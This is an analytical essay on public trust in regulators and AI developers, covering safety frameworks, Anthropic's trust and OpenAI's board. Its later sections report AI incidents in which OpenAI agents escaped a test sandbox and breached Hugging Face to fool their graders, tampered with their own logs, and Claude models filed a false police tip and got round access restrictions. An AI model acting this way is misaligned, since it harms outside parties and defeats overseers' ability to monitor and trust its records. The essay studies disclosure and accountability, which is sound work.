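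There were also doubts about how complete the reform was. Most of the new authority's first staff came from the agency it replaced. In 2022 the authority's officials met the economy ministry privately to discuss letting reactors run for more than 60 years, before the commissioners took up the matter in public. One of the five commissioners voted against the change the following February, though the commission normally decided unanimously.

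### What each country repaired

| Body | What changed afterwards | What trust did next |
|---|---|---|
| CDC | New leaders and new vaccine recommendations in 2025 | Gallup rating stuck near 40% from 2021 to 2024, then 26% in 2026 |
| FAA | Stricter rules for work delegated to manufacturers, same agency | Europe accepted the MAX again in 2021; most of the public had some confidence in federal oversight, but few had a great deal |
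| Japan's nuclear regulator | New independent body and stricter standards, many of the same staff | Supporters of restarting reactors outnumbered opponents only in 2023 |

The way an agency makes decisions can matter a great deal to trust, even though improving it on paper achieves little at first. In the two cases where a government restored good procedures on paper, trust did not recover quickly. But the CDC lost much of its remaining trust when its leaders and its way of making recommendations changed, before anyone could measure the effect on health. A defender of track records could still conclude from the slow recoveries that people care about results, and that a regulator regains trust by going years without an accident. The Japanese evidence is consistent with this, since support for nuclear power recovered while the restarted reactors ran without a serious accident.

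Broken procedures make the news, but the public had good reasons to wait before trusting that the repairs would work. Organisations can adopt the right structures and go on working as before, and the Alaska Airlines accident happened three years after the reform of the FAA. Japan's nuclear authority has shown several times that it will stop a company, but few people outside Japan's energy industry and the areas near its reactors are likely to have followed those decisions.

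Specialists could reach a judgment sooner than passengers could. Europe's aviation regulator could study Boeing's redesign, demand changes and send its own pilots to fly the plane, and it let the MAX fly again less than two years after grounding it. It also kept checking American approvals more closely than before. Passengers could do none of this, and had to judge the FAA by the news and by whether planes crashed.

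## How AI developers' procedures have held under pressure

Boeing needs the FAA's approval before selling a new plane, but frontier AI developers don't need anyone's approval to release a model in the United States or the European Union. As a result, the developers themselves wrote most of the procedures for deciding whether a model is safe enough. Since 2023, several of these procedures have conflicted with what a company's managers wanted, and outsiders have been able to see which prevailed.

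### What safety frameworks promise

In a typical safety framework, the company promises to add certain safeguards if a model crosses a threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. Outsiders can check the text and whatever else the company chooses to show them.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions about them. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

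Low scores are unsurprising in such a young industry, and the criteria build on a scheme that one of the graders had helped to write, so comparing the companies with one another is more informative. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. On governance alone it would score 75 percent, against a median of 20. The companies could therefore have made much stronger commitments by copying one another.

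The frameworks were especially vague about when development would stop. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who could veto a decision. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk was acceptable. Outsiders cannot tell when a company breaks a promise that vague, so concern for its reputation gives the company little reason to keep it. The scores cover only the documents, however, and a company may behave more or less carefully than its framework suggests.

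### Revisions that companies did not announce

A company that finds its framework inconvenient can also revise it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected 43 versions of twelve developers' frameworks and each developer's own account of the changes. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, the threshold, who must act or the strength of the obligation, as when "must" becomes "may". For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

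Companies had published an account for eight of the pairs, which contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account disclosed | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the commitment, or the general kind of commitment, that changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline "silent revision rate" of 64 percent, or (118 + 134)/392, counts partial disclosure as silence. The rate is 30 percent if only the 118 cases with no disclosure are counted. Neither figure includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

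Across all twelve pairs, companies altered 306 existing commitments, weakening, removing or moving to another document 230 of them (75 percent). They also added 173 new commitments. On the strict count, the accounts did not identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold at AI that substantially speeds up research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. It changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", but its announcement described the levels as "sharpened".

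Zhu sees this as a decoupling of formal rules from practice, but draws no conclusion about motive. The people who write the accounts may simply be more enthusiastic about what they have added.

Versions of Claude did much of the classification and Zhu settled the disputed cases, so no second person has checked the results independently. In a sample of changes, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu 94 percent of the time on whether the company's account had pointed to a change, but only 76 percent of the time when they also had to separate full from partial disclosure. The 30 percent figure is therefore more reliable than the 64 percent figure.

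### Boards that may put safety first

A board can dismiss a chief executive, so in principle it can stop a release. In an ordinary company, however, shareholders elect the board and expect it to protect their investment. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) cites law professor Stavros Gadinis, who gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Directors who thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum would still have breached their duty by refusing such a high price.

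OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. This structure lets their directors give up profit for safety but does little to force them to. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come if that benefit became costly.

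A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required, among other conditions, that a safety committee of the foundation's board be able to halt a release. Fortune (2026) reported that one expert thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public.

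### The dispute over the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has an unusual body above its board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The company designed the trust to keep them free of any financial interest, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees choose their own successors. They can use a special class of shares to elect a majority of the company's directors, who can replace its chief executive.

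A large enough majority of stockholders could override the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who worked on the Trust. The required majority would grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The lawyers called the Trust "a kind of modest experiment".

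Critics replied that outsiders could not judge the experiment without knowing how large that majority was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might be able to reach it, and that the threat alone could stop the trustees from doing anything investors disliked. One reader answered that a body is powerless only if investors can trivially overrule it, for example by a simple majority, and put the chance of that below 5 percent. American presidents have power even though Congress can override their vetoes. The disagreement was partly about the word "powerless", since both sides accepted that investors could constrain the Trust. They differed over how much a constrained power is worth when using it would cost investors money.

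*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* later revealed some of the voting thresholds from public records in Delaware, but they did not settle its author's concerns. Then, three weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out a simpler problem. The Trust had the right to fill four of the seven board seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and it had not chosen a replacement. That left three directors on each side, with the chief executive entitled to break a tie. For several months the Trust lacked the majority it had a right to, though it could have restored it by filling the seat.

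The filing on 26 October 2026 made the trust agreement public and introduced a rival to the trustees' power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Trust generally elects a majority of the board, but a single share held by the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if the employees agreed with them. On this reading, the Trust would run the company only after enough founders had left. Critics had worried mainly about investors, but the founders and employees are now best placed to overrule the Trust.

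The trustees, the company and the founders can each enforce the trust agreement. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, an outside investor or group can do so only if it has held at least 10 percent of a defined set of voting shares for a year and keeps holding them throughout the lawsuit. Members of the public, whom the Trust is supposed to benefit, have no right to enforce it.

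The Trust's control over the board has even loosened one check. It makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee.

### What the law adds

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has allowed the state to enforce a large developer's own framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The fine can reach $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues found it legally unclear what would count as a violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, so the maximum fine for one violation equals about eight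 minutes of its revenue. A developer can also avoid a violation by first changing any promise it would otherwise break.

A company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must review their frameworks at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a list of the changes and the reasons for them. They must also report how they use a model internally, though Charnock and colleagues note that the code leaves the details open. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine a developer and require it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers are stronger than any in California's law, but they apply to models already on the market.

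Neither set of rules requires a company to list every commitment it has changed. Zhu proposes that both should, since a company can justify a revision at length without identifying half of what it altered. In Zhu's data, the strict silence rate was 60 percent for the three revisions that companies gave accounts of before California's law took effect, and 67 percent for the five afterwards. The samples are too small to show that the law made no difference, but they give no sign that it helped.

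At the end of 2026, Congress was considering three proposals for stronger rules, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator able to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards for developers.

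All three would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Before Fukushima, Japan's nuclear regulator was similarly placed inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

| Procedure | Who can change it | Who can check it | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | The developer | Anyone can read the text; the developer decides who sees more | The developer |
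| OpenAI's safety committee | OpenAI, if the attorneys general agree | The attorneys general | The committee |
| Anthropic's board and Trust | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | The trustees, and investors with a large enough stake | The board, if it overrules or replaces the chief executive |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature | State officials | Nobody |
| EU code and AI Act | EU institutions | The AI Office | The Commission, once a model is on the market |
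| Bills in Congress | Congress | A new federal regulator | The regulator |

### OpenAI's board in 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company, and investors had no say in choosing its members. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Within five days the company agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. A law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and the dismissal had not been about product safety.

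The board therefore had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not make the dismissal last. Participants in the argument about Anthropic's Trust disagreed about whether the board was bound to fail. One pointed out that in the days after the dismissal, prediction markets often put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50 percent, so observers at the time thought the board might well win. Another replied that the odds reflected only what traders knew, and that Microsoft's position may have made defeat certain all along.

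The board had also neglected much of what makes a procedure legitimate. It gave employees no evidence for its decision and no way to challenge it short of a revolt. Better reasons might not have saved the board, since many employees stood to make money from a planned sale of shares. But directors who want staff to accept the loss of a popular leader need at least some of them to believe the decision was fair, much as the Bundesbank relied on public support when it defied the government.

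### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first framework, published in 2023, included a promise to pause the training of more powerful models if the company could not meet its own safety requirements, regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the framework.

The argument for dropping the promise to pause is that a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals carry on. Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does, and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it can build AI that helps to improve itself. This is the problem Kydland and Prescott described, and it gave outsiders reason to discount the promise from the start.

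Under the new policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has adequately assessed a model's risks and whether its plans for the model are acceptable. Sharma notes an exception that requires both the board and the Trust to approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds relatively little to risks that other developers already create. This is a real check, and it gives the trustees a direct role in some decisions. But somebody has to judge whether a case relies "heavily" on the argument, and Sharma asks who makes sure that the company gets the approvals it needs.

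The argument is risky even when every developer applies it honestly. If five developers each conclude that their next model adds little to the danger from the other four, all five go ahead. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors in a way that could lower standards everywhere.

Anthropic explained at length the main change in version 3.0, the loosening of its unilateral commitments. Zhu found 86 material changes in that version, of which 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, 4 strengthened one and 26 were additions. Anthropic's account omitted 27 of the 86, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of abilities that might require stronger safeguards. Anthropic is the only developer in the study to have published marked-up copies showing every edit, which it did for five revisions, but it did not publish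 one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

### The dismissals at OpenAI in October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job.

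Both accounts could be partly true. A company that shares unreleased models with outside testers needs rules about confidential information, and staff can break those rules while doing useful safety work. A company can also enforce a reasonable rule selectively against people whose findings are unwelcome. Deciding between these explanations would require the messages and OpenAI's record of how it treated similar breaches, and only OpenAI has all of that.

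The dismissals could affect safety whichever account is right. Outside evaluators depend on employees willing to answer awkward questions, and the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. California's law protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. It does not protect them when they talk to a private evaluator, though a problem may first come to light in those conversations.

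### Changing one's mind and breaking one's word

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on the risks of AI, argued in late 2025 that Anthropic's leaders were untrustworthy and that its employees should press for stronger governance. Samin reported that some early investors left conversations with the company's leaders believing that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing that frontier. The company had also written that it would act as though AI might be very hard to control until it had good evidence otherwise, but Samin found no account of what evidence would lead it to call for a halt. Samin also accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its framework and lobbying against strong regulation, and concluded that it would keep its formal commitments only while they were convenient.

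One critic replied that the leaders of AI companies sometimes need to change their minds, so acting against an earlier statement does not prove deceit. The critic also objected that "untrustworthy" means little without a comparison to other AI developers or to companies in general. An Anthropic employee rejected several of Samin's interpretations and mentioned private information that pointed the other way. The employee had also written down in advance what would be grounds for resigning. Such a list may be a good discipline for its author, but outsiders who cannot see the list or the private information are asked to trust the employee's judgement instead of the company's.

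A company that changes its mind, then announces and explains its new policy, has misled nobody, and Anthropic did this when it changed its promise to pause. But on Hawley's account, people who trust a company to do something rely on its commitment, so withdrawing that commitment gives them a reason to rely less on the next one, even if the withdrawal was honest and perhaps wise. This defense is weaker for changes that a company leaves out of its explanation, since readers cannot weigh the reasons for a change they do not know about.

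The dispute over Claude 3 Opus is harder to resolve because nobody wrote down the supposed promise. Investors remembered a commitment, while some employees remembered only a strategy that suited the time. With written frameworks, outsiders such as Zhu can at least count the changes.

In November 2026, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. The organisers had counted more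 than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Such a mixed group may have signed for opposite reasons. Some who want faster progress may see Anthropic's warnings as insincere, while safety researchers may take the warnings seriously and object to the racing. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's models or safeguards are worse than its competitors', and Stelling and colleagues had given its framework the highest grade of the twelve. The charge of inconsistency is stronger because it rests on the company's own documents. According to Mowshowitz's description of the filing, Anthropic would accept evaluators working inside the company but holds that any slowdown has to cover the whole industry. In taking this position, Anthropic explains why it keeps racing but also concedes that its concern about the risks will not be enough to stop it.

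### What the companies could not rewrite

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had sold its first shares to the public by late November 2026. Critics had asked for years to see the company's trust agreement, but Anthropic published it only when it had to file documents with the US securities regulator. This is one of the clearest cases of a procedure changing what a developer did, and the rule came from securities law, which has nothing to do with AI safety.

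Outside duties have also bound the developers. OpenAI could not restructure on its own terms because two attorneys general had the power to object. California can now penalise a company that quietly ignores its framework, and European officials receive each signatory's revisions within days. None of these duties forces a company to keep a particular threshold or to stop a model it considers safe. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model comes closest, but people may already have been harmed by the time it acts.

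The developers' own procedures gave way more easily. Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause, and other companies loosened most of the commitments they revised. OpenAI's board used its power but lost within a week, against the strongest opposition any of these bodies has faced. Anthropic's Trust has not publicly faced such a conflict, so its ability to stop a release remains untested. Its new duty to approve some risk reports may test that ability, if the company publishes the cases in which the trustees refuse approval.

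## How AI developers' safety records are made, and what incidents did to trust

AI developers write most of their own safety procedures and safety records. Each company runs the tests, keeps the logs, and decides which events to investigate and which to publish. Most known incidents inside AI companies became public because the company reported them, so the number of known incidents partly measures how hard a company looked and how much it was willing to admit.

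### Teams that report more errors

The organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found this effect in hospitals. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) compared medication errors in eight hospital units. Units whose nurses rated their manager and their working relationships highly tended to have higher rates of detected errors, although Edmondson had expected better-led teams to make fewer errors. The highest rate was about ten times the lowest. Rates were measured per 1,000 patient-days, so differences in patient numbers do not explain the gap.

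Her explanation was that nurses in the better-led units were more willing to talk about mistakes. A second researcher, who did not know the error rates, observed the units and ranked them by openness, and this ranking closely matched the ranking by detected errors. The study covered only eight units, and nobody knows how many errors each one made, but it is good evidence that counts of detected errors can rank units in the wrong order.

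The same could happen with AI developers. Suppose one developer has ten incidents in a year, finds nine and publishes them all, while another has 40, finds four and publishes two. The second has four times as many incidents, but its published record makes it look more than four times as safe.

Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that, while reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. If customers and legislators judge companies by how many incidents they publish, the easiest way for a company to improve its record is to search for them less. But a company with a bad record could always say that it merely looks harder than its rivals. Outsiders can test that excuse only if the company says how much it searched and how.

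### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and told law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. It had been testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and attacked Hugging Face, where they reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models.

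In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The chronology in its later report suggests that this was less impressive than it sounded. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert followed on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. OpenAI did trace the attack to its own models, but only after Hugging Face had found, stopped and announced it. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have made the connection if Hugging Face had stayed silent.

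OpenAI told the public within a day of learning about the incident, but the details took longer. A few days after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller account, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. It published the report on 26 August. In the meantime, it had disclosed that the models had also got into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests.

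OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine what the models had done. OpenAI had said publicly in July that the models were bent on finding the answers to the test. Their 91-page analysis found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated marking worked so that they could fool it. About 700 agents took part. The agents also tampered with the logs of their own actions.

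Companies and outside reviewers rely on such logs to reconstruct what a model did. If models alter them, a company can publish an inaccurate record in good faith, and an auditor who reads only the logs will repeat the error. Hugging Face's records were valuable partly because OpenAI had not produced them.

OpenAI also limited the outside review. It chose the reviewers, METR and Redwood, and had them study only 7 to 13 July, although the activity leading up to the attack began in May. They received about 1,300 transcripts and thanked OpenAI for an "excellent precedent". Forlini adds that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions its researchers gave the agents, which would help outsiders judge how far the instructions encouraged the behaviour.

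Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model involved, tightened the isolation of its tests, and began monitoring its agents' reasoning and tool use more closely. It accepted slower research while it fixed the weaknesses. It also conceded that it could have responded faster to some early signals, which is an admission about competence rather than integrity.

Much of the coverage described the models as having gone rogue. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that this puts accountability in the wrong place. People chose the goal that the system kept pursuing, lowered its safeguards and relied on containment that failed. This matters for trust because people who blame the model rather than the company may ask only for a better-behaved model, and not who approved the test or who was watching it.

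### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was practising tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a tip as if it came from someone who might know about a case. The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators.

The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If the company had kept quiet, probably nobody outside it would have known. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and published a report two days later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the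 tip "unacceptable".

| | Intrusion at Hugging Face | False tip to the police |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Main attack began 8 July | 18 July |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| When the developer realised | 20 July, after 12 days | 28 September, after 72 days |
| When the developer told the public | 21 July, one day later | 9 October, 11 days later |

In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to tell the police. A legal deadline such as California's 15 days would not have shortened the 72 days, because it starts only when a company discovers an incident. A company that monitors its models poorly can therefore meet every reporting deadline and still report incidents months after they happen.

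The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In some, Claude exploited a basic software flaw, and in others it got round a restriction to reach data that required payment or permission. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also turned off live internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, and began changing how it trains its models. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

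The company did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are decent reasons, but they mean outsiders can't ask the organisations whether the impact really was minimal. The police, who identified themselves, agreed that their own safeguards had limited the harm but objected to any suggestion that this made the event less serious. News coverage also introduced errors. The Straits Times listed the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic's report says only that the company briefed the White House.

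### What Anthropic found when it looked again

Anthropic's other disclosures that summer are the closest parallel in AI to Edmondson's finding. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth case, from January, in a set the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Automated checks flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then examined more closely, finding the same four incidents and no others as serious.

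Anthropic's count therefore rose by a third because the company searched more, not because its models had become more dangerous. Preparing material for an outside evaluator helped bring the fourth case to light before the evaluator had examined anything. The large second search is only partly reassuring, because it depended on a first stage that looked for signs of internet access and a second stage in which one Claude model judged the work of others. Anthropic's earlier search had also seemed adequate until staff found the gap.

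The company also published evidence against itself. In its tests, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic released that transcript. A company that cared only about its image would probably not have run the experiment, so the disclosure is some evidence of integrity. Anthropic's conclusion that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use is less convincing, because nobody outside the company can see most of that use. The October report showed milder forms of the same behaviour, working around an obstacle instead of stopping, in tests unrelated to cyberattacks.

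The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a fifth case on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of a cybersecurity test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, but has since stopped doing so. The incident therefore counts partly against AISI, although AISI did publish it.

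Comparing these figures shows why exposure matters. Nine runs in 43 is about 21 percent, while three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000. The two rates are not directly comparable, because they involved different models, instructions and definitions of an incident. A critic could accurately quote the first, and a company spokesperson could accurately quote the second. Neither figure measures how often Claude behaves like this when a customer uses it, because almost none of the exposure in either case was customer use.

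### Incidents that the law may not cover

OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion to anyone. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term the same way, according to Arnold and Llerena. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that uses deception against its developer to escape control or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

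In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the case might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it met them all, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR and Redwood later found that they had, so the deception condition now looks easier to satisfy. The condition about catastrophic risk remains arguable. The order of events is awkward for the law, because the finding that may trigger the duty to report came only after OpenAI had volunteered the incident and let investigators in. Arnold and Llerena argue more generally that the law should not require a company to have this information before it reports, because the report should produce it.

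They also warn that if a company must report only what it finds in its own risk assessments, and nothing requires those assessments to be thorough, it has an incentive to assess less. Their remedies include minimum standards for assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a developer does not suffer for discovering a problem.

Voluntary schemes have filled part of the gap. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company will track, investigate and publish cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. It included six examples from the previous six months, in one of which an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. OpenAI said that decisions about AI should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves". *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026)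 quotes an industry analyst, Lian Jye Su, who welcomed the framework as a step in the right direction but noted that the process "remains internal and voluntary". Because OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, the six examples don't show how often such behavior occurs.

Companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, says it is unclear how they use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes such information-sharing channels as being at an early stage and recommends learning from aviation and nuclear energy.

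Aviation has a well-tested answer to the disclosure problem. Since 1976 pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which cannot punish them. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. People don't treat the tens of thousands of reports a year as proof that flying is getting more dangerous. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists the choices that shape any such system, including who must report, who receives the reports, whether harm must already have occurred, and whether the reporter can stay anonymous. On these points the American state laws are close to the opposite of aviation's scheme, since they mostly require reports only after harm and identify the company to the authority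 that can fine it. Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI, though, because removing a name hides one pilot among many thousands, while there are so few frontier developers that an anonymous report would often identify its author.

### Cruise and Waymo

Driverless cars leave a better record of their accidents because crashes happen in public, the cars film them, and regulators can demand the footage. Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors, lost its California permits in a dispute over such footage.

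On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, Cruise had shown officials the video only up to the first stop, but Cruise said it had shown them the whole video.

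A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that staff had meant to show regulators the full video, but that poor internet connections had interfered in some meetings. It also found that nobody had told the regulators about the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew. The firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude to regulators, not a plan to deceive. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the next month.

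Another driver caused the first collision, so if Cruise had given a frank account on the first day, it would have faced a frightening but explicable fault in its software. The omission made a failure of competence look like a failure of integrity, and the company did not survive it. Regulators could discover the omission because a complete recording existed and they had the authority to obtain it. The equivalent record at an AI company is the transcript of what a model did, which no American regulator can routinely demand.

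Waymo publishes its crashes along with its miles, so outsiders such as the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety could compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. In 2024, the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo staff, compared liability claims over 25 million of Waymo's miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. Claims are a good source because people seeking compensation file them, and Waymo cannot leave any out.

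Even so, Waymo's published rates did not capture every safety problem. In late 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses about 20 times. No child was hurt, so a rate of injuries per mile could not have revealed the problem. Waymo recalled its software that December, after federal regulators had opened an investigation. In the Hugging Face case, the victim's own logs provided the evidence, but most people who receive an AI-written email or a false tip have no such record.

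### Trust in AI companies before the incidents

Surveys from before 2026 give a baseline, and it was low. The answers also depended on exactly what the pollster asked.

| Survey of US adults | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, August 2024 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% had not too much or none |
| Gallup and Bentley University, 2023 and 2025 | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | "Some" or "a lot" rose from 21% to 31% |
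| Edelman, a public relations firm, 2019 and 2024 | Trust in AI companies to do what is right | Fell from 50% to 35% |

Gallup's figure rose while Edelman's fell, and both may be right. Gallup asked about businesses in general, which would include a bank with a chatbot. Its survey began in 2023, when most people had only just heard of such tools. Edelman asked about the companies that make AI. People may have become more relaxed about businesses using AI but more suspicious of its developers, although the surveys also differ in their years and answer scales.

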